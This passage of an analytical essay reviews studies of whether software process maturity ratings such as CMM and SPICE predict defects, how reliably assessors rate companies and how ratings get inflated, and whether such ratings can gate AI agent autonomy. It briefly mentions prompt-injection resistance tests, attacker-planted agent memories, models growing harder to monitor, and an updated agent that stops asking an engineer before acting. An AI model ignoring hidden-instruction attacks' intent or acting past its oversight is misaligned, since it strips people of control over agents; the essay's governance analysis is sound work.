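The payment company could tolerate a misspelt button but not a fault that deletes payment records. A customer therefore needs to know whether mature processes prevent serious defects or mainly catch the easy ones. Under Hewlett-Packard's own improvement programme, serious defects fell less than defects overall. After nine years, defect density had fallen to a sixth of its original level, but critical and serious defects had fallen only to two-fifths of theirs. If the company had started with 60 defects,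 20 of them serious, it would have ended with 10, 8 of them serious.

In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2012), Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter studied 7,545 defects in an inventory management system that grew to 7.7 million lines over 20 years. The developer rose from CMM Level 1 to Level 5 in that time. The developer and customer checked each other's defect reports, and teams from outside the division assessed its maturity.

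A defect counted as severe if it crashed the program or made a major function fail. The researchers estimated the probability that a known defect was severe, allowing for the size and complexity of the product and for how ambiguous the customer's requirements were. They separated defects found before the customer accepted the software from those found in live use. For a product of average size and complexity, they estimated these shares:

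| Level | Severe share before acceptance | Severe share in live use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 80% |
| 2 | 61% | 68% |
| 3 | 58% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 39% |
| 5 | 53% | 26% |

In live use, each additional level reduced the probability that a defect was severe by about 14 percentage points. This is the most encouraging result for defenders of maturity gates, because customers most want to avoid failures in live systems. However, the table gives the share of defects that were severe, not the number. A company with 8 severe defects out of 10 has a worse share than one with 12 out of 40, but the second company has more severe defects. Harter and colleagues rely on earlier research, including the work on 30 products, to show that the total number of defects also falls.

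The result for defects found before acceptance is fragile. The raw correlation between level and severity was practically zero (−0.009), though the more mature division was also building more complex products, which could have hidden a benefit. Even after the researchers allowed for size, complexity and ambiguity, the effect of level was not significant at the usual threshold. It became significant only when they let the effect vary with each of these factors.

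For large products, the share of pre-acceptance defects that were severe fell from 69% at Level 1 to 44% at Level 5, but for small ones it rose slightly, from 58% to 61%. Complex products benefited far more than simple ones, and clear requirements helped too. This makes sense if CMM mainly helps coordinate many people on difficult work. These differences also mean that a customer can't assume a high level brings the same benefit on a small job.

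The large number of defects makes the study look more precise than it is. The defects came from roughly 70 products, and all the defects in one product share the same maturity score. The division's level also changed only a few times in 20 years, so many other changes could explain the trend. Harter and colleagues checked several of these, such as team experience and staff turnover, and found no significant effect.

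Some further support comes from the thirteenth year, when the division fell from Level 3 to Level 2 before recovering a year later. Harter and colleagues report that a larger share of defects was severe while the level was lower. Steadily improving tools would not produce that pattern, but a single brief fall could have many causes. A crisis that disrupted the division's processes, for example, might also have distracted its programmers.

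### Sixty-one projects from a consultant's files

A gate compares different companies, so evidence from a single company can't settle how well it would work. Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012), in *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density*, used data on 61 projects that came from the consultancy of Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement. They found no significant difference in defect density between projects from companies with a CMMI assessment and other projects. Shah (2014), in *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality*, gives the full figures:

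| Group | Projects | Mean defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Not assessed | 29 | 13.5 |
| Assessed, all levels | 32 | 12.5 |
| Assessed at Level 1 | 9 | 13.9 |
| Assessed at Level 3 | 14 | 12.1 |
| Assessed at Level 5 | 9 | 11.7 |

Sceptics could easily overstate the headline result, because the assessed group includes nine projects from Level 1 companies, whose assessments found no settled way of working. Without them, the assessed projects average 11.9 defects per thousand lines of code, about 12% fewer than the unassessed ones. Being assessed is not in itself a sign of quality, but a gate on agent autonomy would depend on the level a company reached.

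Among the assessed companies, defect density differed by a statistically significant amount between Levels 1 and 3, but not between Levels 3 and 5. The differences were small, which weakens the case for gates. Defect density was 13% lower at Level 3 than at Level 1, whereas the coefficient from the single division implies a reduction of 83%. Shah and colleagues conclude that maturity affects quality less than one might expect.

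One figure describes a division improving over time, while the other describes companies at different levels. They may also count different defects. Even so, a customer choosing between suppliers is making a comparison closer to Shah's, and would be unwise to expect anything like 83%.

Shah's data also have problems. The nine projects at Level 1 average 13.9 defects per thousand lines with a standard deviation of only 0.25, which is remarkably uniform for separate software projects, so some of the figures may be estimates rather than counts. Shah acknowledges that he had no control over how the companies or the consultancy collected the data. For some projects, the consultancy had measured size by the functions a program offers, which Shah had to convert into lines of code.

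Project size could distort the comparison as well. In Agrawal and Chari's data, larger projects had much lower defect density, with a correlation of −0.86 between the logarithms of the two. Shah compared the levels without adjusting for size. If companies at Level 3 tended to run larger projects, some of their small advantage may be due to size rather than maturity.

Shah's thesis also covers 93 NASA projects, labelled in the data set as having low, medium or high process maturity. Average defect density was 50 in the low group, 43 in the medium and 36 in the high. Only the difference between low and medium was statistically significant. The reduction from low to high is 27%, larger than in the consultancy's data but far below the estimate from the single division.

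In both data sets, the clearest difference is between organisations with little process and those with a moderate amount. A gate at Level 2 or 3 therefore has more support than one that reserves the riskiest work for Level 5. The higher levels may also help, but the samples may have been too small to detect it.

### Forecasts at Level 5

Agrawal and Chari studied only organisations at Level 5, the highest level. They collected data on 37 projects from four of the 141 such organisations in the world at the time, choosing these four because they were available. They tested which features of a project predicted its effort, duration and defects. The possible predictors included complexity, the team's skill and pressure to finish early, all of which had mattered in earlier research, but only the size of the software was significant.

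From a sample of 37 Level 5 projects at four organisations, researchers inferred that highly mature processes protect a project from most other things that can go wrong. If so, a customer could rely on a Level 5 supplier even when the schedule was tight. But the study included no projects from lower levels. The effects of skill and schedule pressure might have been just as hard to detect in a sample of 37 Level 2 projects, especially if the four organisations employed similar people and ran similar projects. All but three of the projects were business applications.

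The models predicted effort and duration to within about 12% on average, but their predictions for defects were off by about 49%. Agrawal and Chari counted the defects that customers found in the first three months of use. If the model predicted 20 defects for a new system, an average error would mean that the true number was perhaps 13 or 39. So even at Level 5, a customer could forecast when software would arrive much more accurately than how well it would work.

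### Large and small organisations

El Emam and Birk tested whether the size of an organisation matters. They used two years of assessments from around the world, made under ISO/IEC 15504, the standard that rates each process separately. The assessors rated how well each project designed, wrote, integrated and tested software. Questionnaires then covered six kinds of performance, such as keeping to budget and satisfying customers.

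El Emam and Birk compared three processes with six kinds of performance, giving 18 possible links. They counted a link only if the correlation was at least 0.3 and statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, they found seven links. Five of these involved the design process, which was associated with better performance on everything except productivity. In smaller organisations, they found only one link, between design and keeping to schedule.

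A correlation of 0.3 is modest. If the ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-rated of two random projects also performs better is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where *r* is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.3 this gives 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and for 0.5 it gives 67%. A government buying from hundreds of suppliers could benefit from such an advantage. A customer with one supplier and one agent would still be wrong quite often.

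El Emam and Birk offer two explanations for the weak results in small organisations. The ratings may not suit them, since a team of ten can coordinate without the documents that an assessor looks for. Or process may matter less when few people need to work together. Either explanation would weaken the case for a gate that holds a small company to the same standard as a bank. If the payment company had 30 IT staff, these results would give its customers little reason to care about its rating.

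Other researchers reached different conclusions about size. Goldenson and Herbsleb (1995) surveyed people in organisations that had been through CMM assessments, and found that those with higher maturity reported better performance regardless of size. Lee and Kim (1992) found that standardised processes were associated with success in smaller organisations but not in large ones. El Emam and Briand (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that the benefits depend on context, but that the evidence did not settle which features of the context matter. A customer therefore can't yet confidently correct for size. El Emam and Birk also measured performance by people's opinions of their own projects, and did not count defects.

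### Selection and missing failures

Most of these studies find at least a weak relationship in the expected direction. But some biases affect many of them in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

Higher levels may be associated with fewer defects partly because successful organisations are more likely to seek high ratings. Imagine 20 companies in which the level makes no difference to quality. The ten large companies have 4 defects per thousand lines, because they can pay for better engineers, and eight of them are at Level 3. The ten small companies have 8 defects per thousand lines, and only two of them are at Level 3. The rest are at Level 1. The Level 3 companies would average 4.8 defects per thousand lines, and the Level 1 companies would average 7.2.

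| | Large companies | Small companies | Average defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Level 1 | 2 | 8 | 7.2 |

The Level 3 companies have a third fewer defects on average, even though no company would gain anything by rising a level. Comparing large companies only with other large ones would reveal this. Adjusting statistically for size does much the same, but researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. Good managers, for example, may both improve the software and decide to seek a rating, but few data sets record how good a company's managers are.

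Unpublished failures make the evidence look better still. El Emam and Birk say published case studies are mainly success stories because companies whose efforts failed rarely want to publicise it, and companies at low levels often don't keep the records needed to show what happened. Suppose 20 companies adopt CMM and it has no effect, but by chance defects fall by 20% at half of them and rise by 20% at the other half. If only the first half publish, readers will see an average improvement of 20%. Combining the published studies would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

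Measurement can also bias the results against mature organisations. A company that tests thoroughly finds more of its defects, so it may report a higher defect density than a careless competitor with worse software. Errors in the ratings would usually weaken the correlation too. The true relationship could be stronger than a study like Shah's suggests, but nobody knows whether these effects outweigh the biases in CMM's favour.

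The studies are also less independent than they look. The four papers by Harter, Slaughter and their co-authors all describe the systems integration division of a large information technology company, probably the same one, so they should count as increasingly detailed evidence about one organisation rather than four confirmations. That organisation was not typical, since it eventually reached Level 5 and gave researchers two decades of records. All of this research used CMM, early versions of CMMI or related standards, and most of the software is more than 15 years old.

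The best way to find out whether rising a level improves software would be an experiment, but nobody can assign companies to maturity levels at random. Evidence from individual programmers comes a little closer to an experiment. Mark Paulk, who had earlier been one of the main writers of CMM, analysed data from a course in which programmers adopted increasingly disciplined methods over a series of assignments (*An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, 2005). As they moved from ad hoc to disciplined methods, the quality of the weakest quarter's work improved more than fourfold and that of the strongest quarter more than twofold.

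Because Paulk compared the same people before and after, differences in talent can't explain the improvement. Some of it could come from practice, since the disciplined methods came later in the course, or from chance, since people who do unusually badly at first tend to do better next time. The results are also about how individuals work, not how assessors rate companies. Still, they make it plausible that disciplined methods improve software.

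Paulk also found that people can follow a process consistently and still do it badly. Programmers might review every piece of code, as the process required, but read it faster than the speed recommended for finding defects. An appraiser who checked only whether the reviews took place would give them full credit.

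## How reliable a maturity rating is and how it can be inflated

A stricter appraiser might time the programmers' reviews and refuse to give the company credit for them. If the rating depends on which appraiser a company gets, a maturity gate will grant some agent permissions by luck. *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) treats an assessment as a subjective measurement because people assign the scores.

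The reliability of maturity ratings worried buyers early on. Goldenson and colleagues cite a 1992 article by David Card about teams that assessed the same organisation and got inconsistent results. They also cite a contract competition in which the buyer stressed having one team assess all the bidders. That works for a single contract, but no team could assess every company that wants to run a powerful agent.

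### Two teams with the same evidence

Most of the research on agreement between assessors comes from the SPICE trials, in which volunteers tried out the standard that became ISO/IEC 15504. Researchers split an assessment team into two groups with similar training and experience. Both groups attended the same interviews and read the same documents, then rated the organisation's processes without consulting each other.

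Two groups that rated at random would still agree sometimes, so the researchers used a statistic called kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of ratings on which the groups agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Goldenson and colleagues report two such comparisons, each from a different organisation. The last column below follows from the formula.

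| Process | Ratings that agreed | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing software | 77% | 0.59 | about 44% |
| Managing quality | 78% | 0.70 | about 27% |

A common rule of thumb classes the first kappa as "moderate" and the second as "substantial", but the groups still disagreed on more than a fifth of the ratings. They also agreed less about high capability levels than about low ones, which is a problem for a gate that allows the riskiest agents only at the top levels. *Interrater agreement in SPICE-based assessments* (El Emam, Goldenson and colleagues, 1996) likewise found at least moderate agreement that varied from process to process.

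*Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* (El Emam, Briand and Smith, 1996), a larger and less reassuring study, compared two independent assessors' ratings of 15 processes. Agreement on six of them fell below the minimum the researchers had set. In three of those six, the cause was systematic bias by either the internal or the external assessor. Bias is worse for a gate than random disagreement because a company can seek out an assessor who is consistently lenient.

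Later results were better. Jung and Goldenson describe agreement across the SPICE trials as reasonably high. They also report a pilot CMMI appraisal in which two teams separately rated everything up to Level 5. The teams differed on only 5 of 79 goals, each time because new wording in the model was hard to interpret.

In the first phase of the trials, all 34 assessors who answered said that their team had reached consensus with no more than moderate difficulty. But 9 of them, and 10 of the 27 respondents from assessed organisations, thought the results depended too much on the team's expertise and judgement. *An Empirical Evaluation of the ISO/IEC 15504* (2000) found that the lead assessors of 57 later assessments generally considered the standard's model useful, but they too had doubts about consistency and repeatability.

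The split-team design probably makes ratings look more reliable than they are, because the trials tested whether assessors judge the same evidence similarly but not whether they would gather the same evidence. Two separate appraisals of one company would examine different projects and interview different people.

### Small errors and staged levels

Under a staged rule one goal can decide the level, so a difference on 5 goals out of 79 can change the rating. CMM has 20 goals at Level 2, 17 at Level 3, 6 at Level 4 and 9 at Level 5. If a company deserves to pass all of them, but assessors wrongly fail each goal independently with a small probability *q*, the company passes any *n* goals with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

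| Level sought | Goals required | Chance of passing if *q* = 1% | Chance of passing if *q* = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 82% | 54% |
| 3 | 37 | 69% | 32% |
| 4 | 43 | 65% | 27% |
| 5 | 52 | 59% | 21% |

An error rate of 1% would cause nearly a third of the companies that deserved Level 3 to miss it. The real share is probably much lower, because assessors present draft findings before they rate anything, and a company can answer a mistaken criticism with the missing evidence. But nobody at the company has a reason to point out a mistake in its favour, so checking drafts with the company removes only the errors that would lower its level. The errors that remain will tend to raise it.

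### The 2002 study of consistency

Jung and Goldenson studied internal consistency in 676 CMM appraisals reported to the SEI between January 2000 and April 2002. Humphrey and Curtis had claimed this property for the SEI's early questionnaire. If ratings of the process areas within a level don't correlate, the level is an arbitrary grouping.

They first used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. It produced three groups. They then measured the consistency of each group with Cronbach's alpha, which for *N* process areas with an average correlation of *r* is approximately

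$$\alpha = \frac{Nr}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

Alpha approaches 1 as the areas become more closely related. The usual minimum for important decisions is 0.9.

| Group | CMM levels | Appraisals analysed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project implementation | 2 | 676 | 0.95 |
| Organisation implementation | 3 | 408 | 0.96 |
| Quantitative process implementation | 4 and 5 | 78 | 0.97 |

The first row covers five process areas, so an alpha of 0.95 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.79. Jung and Goldenson left out the sixth, subcontract management, because three-quarters of the organisations had not been assessed on it.

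These results are strong evidence that Levels 2 and 3 are not random collections of good ideas. Levels 4 and 5 came out as a single group, which suggests that appraisals don't clearly distinguish them. But few organisations could have shown a difference. Of the 78 assessed on every area, 52 had reached Level 5 and so passed them all, and only eight were at exactly Level 4.

Part of the consistency may come from the model itself. The staged rule gives no credit for six of Level 3's seven process areas, so a company that wants Level 3 has good reason to introduce all seven together. Their scores would then rise together even if the areas were barely related. Other data give this some support. When Curtis analysed questionnaires from three organisations in 1996, the goals of Levels 2 and 3 fell into several groups, such as planning and coordinated commitments, that did not match the levels.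 Krishnan and Kellner rated 45 projects at one large company on a five-point scale and got an alpha of only 0.70.

The study also doesn't show that organisations acquire practices in a fixed order. Level 2 and Level 3 practices could form two distinct groups whichever level companies adopted first, even if the order varied between companies.

To test the order of the levels, researchers would have to look for organisations that satisfy Level 3 goals but fail Level 2 goals. Staged ratings hide these organisations by placing them all at Level 1. Jung and Goldenson recommend studying such cases more closely. Until someone does, the CMM appraisals don't support the claim that controls have to come in sequence, and the claim rests on arguments about particular controls, such as the need to find an agent before restricting it.

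### Averages and minimums

Even if assessors agree on every rating, the rule that combines the ratings can change the verdict. The draft maturity model on the Cloud Security Alliance's labs site averages scores for seven dimensions. Take a company that scores 5 on six of them and 1 on human oversight:

$$\frac{6 \times 5 + 1}{7} \approx 4.4$$

A gate set at 4 would let this company run its most powerful agents, although its human oversight is at the lowest level. A staged rule would put it at Level 1. For a gate on autonomy, the staged rating is much more accurate, because excellent training records don't help anyone stop an agent at night.

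Averaging dampens scoring errors better than taking the minimum does. Suppose a company deserves 4 on all seven dimensions, and assessors have an independent 10% chance of scoring each one a point too low. The average will fall by only 0.1 in expectation, but the minimum will fall to 3 with a probability of 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). Although the minimum is better at catching a dangerous weakness, it is also more likely to penalise a company for an assessor's mistake.

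Applying the minimum to fewer dimensions can avoid much of this dilemma. If only three dimensions matter for the agent, the chance of a wrongful failure drops to 27%, and a weakness in any of the three still blocks the agent. This is another reason to prefer a short list of relevant controls to a full staged level.

### Ways to raise a rating without improving

Companies can also influence their ratings, most obviously by choosing what the assessors see. In the appraisals that Jung and Goldenson studied, the median number of projects examined was four, and the resulting level applied to the whole unit under appraisal. If half of a company's 40 projects follow the official process, four picked at random would all follow it only about 5% of the time, but a company that picks the four itself can ensure that they all do.

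A company can also put forward its best division and then advertise that division's level as if it covered the whole company. Under the SEI's method, the organisation's sponsor could also decide whether to receive ratings. The SEI had no ratings for 31 of the 707 appraisals of this type reported in the period. Some of those sponsors may have wanted only advice, but the option also let a company keep a disappointing rating off the record.

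Companies can coach staff before appraisal interviews. The median appraisal involved 30 staff from technical areas such as configuration management, which is few enough to coach. The SEI had some protection against pressure from managers, since nobody was supposed to share a group interview with their own boss. This makes it easier for an engineer to admit that nobody follows the rollback procedure, but it doesn't prevent the company from rehearsing the procedure with the engineer beforehand.

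Companies generally hire the people who appraise them, so an appraiser with a reputation for strictness may lose business. The SEI collected the appraisal reports but did not certify the levels in them.

An experiment in another field provides good evidence that this arrangement matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random, were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories went on to pollute less. Software appraisals involve more judgement than pollution readings, which probably gives a friendly appraiser more room to inflate a rating.

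Self-assessment involves no appraiser at all. It is cheap and works well enough for a company that wants to find its own weaknesses, but an organisation that grades itself to win permissions has a conflict of interest. This problem later arose with the cybersecurity scores of American defence contractors.

### Disputed high ratings and the reforms

Outsourcing companies used high CMM levels as a selling point, and in 2004 the trade magazine CIO reported that some of them exaggerated their levels or lied about them. Curtis later admitted that some Level 5 assessments had been inaccurate, which suggests that genuine appraisals could also be wrong. Levels 4 and 5 require statistical control of the work, and appraisers could disagree about how much was enough.

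In 2006 the SEI made ratings expire after three years and required a signed statement of what each appraisal had covered, so customers could tell a division's rating from a company's. It later introduced a separate certification for people who lead appraisals at Levels 4 and 5. CMMI 2.0, released in 2018, added random sampling of projects, which makes it much harder for companies to show assessors only their best work.

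These changes are sensible, and a customer should trust a current benchmark appraisal more than a CMM certificate from 2003. However, appraised companies still choose and pay their appraisers. The reforms apply to CMMI, while most maturity models for AI agents rely on self-assessment or surveys and have nothing comparable.

### AgentStripes and its own reliability

Naik and colleagues found no maturity, readiness or governance model for agents that reported how consistently it assigned its levels. In October 2026 they published consistency figures for AgentStripes, which grades agent releases rather than organisations.

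Software gathers a release's documentation, configuration and code into a dossier of up to 90,000 characters. Three language-model judges then rate each of the 40 properties from 0 to 3 and quote passages that support their ratings, and software checks that the quotations exist. Fixed rules turn the middle rating for each property into an overall level from 0 to 7 "stripes". Some properties act as gates, so an agent that runs generated code outside a sandbox cannot rise above one stripe, whatever its total score.

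Naik and colleagues applied this to 30 public agent projects. They did not run the agents, so no project could receive more than two stripes. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. The judges could not determine a level for the other 12 because they had not seen a file or passage they needed. The median project had over 130 text files, and the median dossier showed 11.

They then had new panels of judges repeat the work:

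| What changed | Projects | Ratings that matched exactly | Levels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only | 8 | 90% | 8 of 8 |
| Judges, who could now read nothing but the dossier | 30 | 91% | 27 of 30 |
| Judges and, for most projects, the dossier | 22 | 84% | 11 of 22 |

In the last row, half the levels changed although 84% of the ratings matched. Kappa for the levels was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from chance, compared with 0.79 in the second row. The percentages cover only properties that both panels could rate. If the file that limits an agent's running time is missing from the dossier, the judges can't rate that property, the gate becomes undetermined and the model assigns the lower of the possible levels. One missing file can therefore lower a project's level while hardly affecting the agreement between ratings.

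The SPICE trials tested only the easier condition, in which both groups had the same evidence. Human appraisers would probably cope better with gaps than the judges did, since they can ask for a document when they notice it is missing. But the judges' result suggests that agreement on fixed evidence does not prove a level is repeatable. It also gives reason to doubt that grades for agents will be more dependable than grades for organisations.

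The levels also depended heavily on the choice of thresholds. Thirteen of the 30 levels changed when Naik and colleagues lowered the rating needed to pass the safety gate from 2 to 1. By contrast, none of 2,000 random variations in the scoring weights and credits changed more than one project's level. They had set the thresholds by their own judgement and revised other rules after seeing early results. All the judges came from one family of models, so they may share mistakes, and no human rated the same projects for comparison.

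Naik and colleagues say that a level should not be used to decide whether to accept an agent for deployment, or as a certificate or a prediction of incidents. They intend it to help developers plan improvements and to help adopters see which safeguards a release has. They also say that a level is not a result unless it is reported with the range of possible levels, the versions of the judges and the strength of the evidence.

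### Recording who checked each claim

The same criticism applies to the OWASP matrix, which does not record who verified a claim about governance. A customer who sees only a green cell can't tell whether the company reached it because its security manager filled in a form or because outsiders tested its kill switch.

AgentStripes grades the evidence for each rating separately from the rating itself, a remedy that organisational models could borrow. The third column below applies its evidence scale to one of the payment company's controls, the ability to stop the repair agent in an emergency.

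| Grade | Source of the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, because the assessor could not check | The assessor received nothing about how to stop the agent |
| E1 | Documentation or the developer's own declaration | A written policy describes a kill switch, or the company simply says that it has one |
| E2 | Code or configuration | The assessor finds the switch in the agent's settings |
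| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | The company supplies logs of its drills |
| E4 | A published test that anyone can rerun | A customer repeats the drill from a published script |
| E5a | The assessor's own tests | The assessor triggers the switch and the agent stops |
| E5b | Tests independent of developer and assessor | A third party does the same |

One precedent for this idea is the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. It keeps its rating of how rigorously a laboratory has examined a product separate from the security features the product is supposed to have.

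Grades of this kind would limit several forms of inflation. Coaching staff for interviews wouldn't make a broken kill switch work, and a company that copied a policy from a template would get no further than E1. Faking a rating would also become more expensive, and a certificate can separate good companies from bad ones only if it is expensive to fake. AgentStripes also requires the assessor's party type, so readers know whether the developer, a customer or someone independent did the grading.

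The grades work better as a minimum requirement than as part of a total score. AgentStripes multiplies each rating, as a fraction of 3, by a credit for its evidence, which is 0.5 for documentation and usually 0.7 for code. A "strong" safeguard that exists only on paper therefore scores 3/3 × 0.5 = 0.50, while an "adequate" one found in the code scores 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.47. A company could exploit this by describing its controls more impressively. Above two stripes, AgentStripes prevents this by requiring the main safety behaviours to appear in actual runs. For example, a test of whether an agent resists hidden instructions needs at least 20 attacks that the developer has not seen, with five repetitions of each, and the agent fails the test if it fails any of them.

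Of the 22 projects that passed the gate for basic properties, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one property. Naik and colleagues tried a stricter rule that required evidence from code or better for everything except the agent's stated purpose. Under this rule, 12 of the 21 projects with at least one stripe fell to zero, largely because the only evidence that anyone could run them was their own instructions.

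Stronger evidence costs more, and a company with dozens of agents could hardly pay for independent tests of every control on each one. A gate could require E1 for matters such as ownership and reserve E5a for the few controls that limit the damage when an agent fails. For the payment company, those would be the kill switch and the ability to restore payment records. An assessor could test both in an afternoon on a copy of the system.

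## Whether the software evidence applies to AI agents

An afternoon of tests would give a customer direct evidence about the payment company's kill switch. A customer who relies on the company's maturity level has to make a longer inference. Researchers found that more disciplined software projects tended to have somewhat fewer defects, and the customer must assume that the same discipline will keep an AI agent out of trouble next year. That is reasonable only under certain conditions:

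- The way the company works stays stable long enough for a rating to describe it.
- The agent's work resembles the work on which researchers tested CMM.
- A rating of the whole organisation describes the team that runs the agent.

### Processes that change faster than ratings

The division that Harter and colleagues studied changed maturity level only a few times in 20 years, so its rating probably described its programmers' work fairly well at any given time. Companies that adopt AI can change much faster. At Spotify, AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of code changes that engineers merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify then reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo changes.

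An appraisal before such a surge might correctly find that reviewers read every change carefully. If the number of changes then doubled with the same number of reviewers, each change would get half as much attention, even though the written process had stayed the same.

Supporters of maturity gates could reply that Spotify noticed the problem and adapted, which is what Level 5 is meant to measure. This is a good reason to value the ability to adapt, but the evidence that Level 5 companies do better than Level 3 companies was weak even for ordinary software.

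### A new model under an old rating

Conventional software generally behaves the same way until somebody changes the program, its data or the systems around it. Configuration management relies on this, because staff who record every change know what is running. An agent's behaviour also depends on a language model, which often runs on another company's servers. That company can change the model without telling its customers, and Naik and colleagues list such unannounced changes among the new ways agents fail.

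Suppose the payment company's agent used to ask an engineer for help when two log entries contradicted each other, but after an update it picks the likelier explanation and carries on. An appraiser would still give the company the same maturity level, because its policies, staff and records have not changed. The company could reduce the risk from such updates by requiring a fixed model version in its contract and running a standard set of test cases every day. Its maturity level would be useful evidence here only if appraisers had checked for those precautions.

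In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A company's monitoring might therefore become less effective after a model upgrade, even if staff carried it out exactly as before.

*When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) tested how much the effect of a written procedure depends on the model. Agents did simulated healthcare tasks with and without about 5,200 characters of governance instructions at the start of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 24% of prior-authorisation tasks (getting an insurer to approve treatment in advance) without the instructions and 40% with them. The instructions made almost no difference to some other leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 12% to 32% on the same kind of task, but its score for reviewing treatment requests on the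 insurer's behalf fell by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On a weaker model, the full procedure lowered the average score from 0.43 to 0.39. A single sentence telling the agent to check that its changes had been saved raised it to 0.59.

There were only 25 tasks of each kind, so the improvement from 24% to 40% amounts to four more tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Johnson and Naimi measured whether agents finished their work, not whether they caused harm, and a prompt is only a small part of how a company governs its agents. But if the same instructions can help one model and hinder another, a company can't assume its procedures will still work after it changes models.

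### Different work and different failures

The CMM studies mostly counted defects in code that people wrote. A programmer who fixes a faulty line can usually expect it to stay fixed, whereas an agent may handle the same log entry correctly nine times and mishandle it the tenth. Naik and colleagues also list failures with no close equivalent in most of the software those studies covered, such as runs that never end and false memories that an attacker plants in an agent, so appraisers in the 1990s had no reason to check for protections against them.

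Some practices should carry over to agents anyway. A record of every version helps staff undo a bad change whether a person or an agent made it, and Bull's inspections of repairs would probably catch some of an agent's mistakes too. This is evidence for those particular practices, but a maturity level includes many others.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, object that maturity models for agents record whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether they suit the failure at hand. They distinguish four places where failures arise and match each to a field that has studied similar problems:

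| Where the failure arises | Example | Field to draw on |
|---|---|---|
| In a single agent | The agent drifts away from its goal | Control theory |
| Between agents | One agent's error spreads to others through shared memory | Complex adaptive systems |
| Between agents and their supervisors | Agents produce more decisions than people can follow | Cybernetics |
| Across all of a company's agents | Quality falls without anyone noticing | Site reliability engineering |

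Telukunta and colleagues give an invented example. An agent that sorts IT support requests mistakes a harmless login for a stolen password and records this in a data store that other agents read. Those agents lock accounts and isolate laptops. Staff then face thousands of alerts that look like separate problems, while the dashboards show every agent working normally.

A company could approve each of these agents carefully and still be exposed, because the danger lies in how errors spread. If each error causes *k* further errors on average, and *k* is below 1, one initial error leads to an expected total of

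$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The expected total is 2 errors when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* reaches 1, the expected total grows without limit until something stops the spread. Testing agents one at a time doesn't measure *k*, so a company with excellent test records could still not know how close it is to that point.

The objection is sound, but it applies to some maturity models more than others. OWASP's Level 3 requires kill switches and rules that software can enforce, which address particular failures. Telukunta and colleagues propose their own five-level model. Like the others, it needs evidence that higher levels go with fewer incidents.

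Johnson and Naimi's results give some support to the idea that controls should fit the task. When they added a description of what a finished job would look like in each case, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 68% of prior-authorisation tasks, compared with 40% under the general procedure. In care management, however, it completed only 40% with the added description and 56% under the general procedure, so tailored controls need testing as well.

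### One company, many teams

The payment company's rating might come mainly from the large teams that maintain its website, while three engineers run the repair agent. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation, and found that organisations often work in several ways at once. Two of the researchers had earlier published a five-level maturity model, but the team now thinks a single scale hides more than it shows.

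The researchers propose a profile of eight dimensions, in which a higher level isn't necessarily better. They hypothesise that what matters is whether the authority an organisation gives an agent fits its ability to contain, trace and oversee it. Too much authority creates danger, and too many controls on a minor agent waste effort. This hypothesis describes the payment company's choice well, but nobody has tested it yet. Some of the interviewees also came from the researchers' own networks, so the interviews can't show how common such differences are.

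The foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes an AI pilot at Adidas that had very different results across teams. Teams that could change their software independently and get quick feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while those tied closely to the company's central business system saw little or no benefit. The example concerns productivity, but a single rating for the whole company would have hidden this difference between teams.

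The gap between an organisation's maturity rating and the work is even wider for agents from outside suppliers, because the customer's controls don't cover the supplier's code, prompts or tests (Forrester, *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*).

Even moderate gaps of this kind can remove much of a rating's value. Suppose that the correlation between a project's rated process and its performance is 0.3, the smallest that El Emam and Birk counted. Suppose also that the organisation's process has a correlation of 0.7 with the team's, and that the team's process at the appraisal has a correlation of 0.7 with its process a year later. If nothing else connects the rating to the results, the correlations multiply:

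$$0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.15$$

The company with the higher rating would then do better in about 55% of random pairs, compared with 60% when the correlation is 0.3. The two values of 0.7 are guesses, and the calculation still treats the agent as an ordinary software project.

### Two simulations of mature governance

Direct evidence about agents would avoid these problems. Two 2026 papers report that better governance sharply reduces agent incidents, but both rely on simulations.

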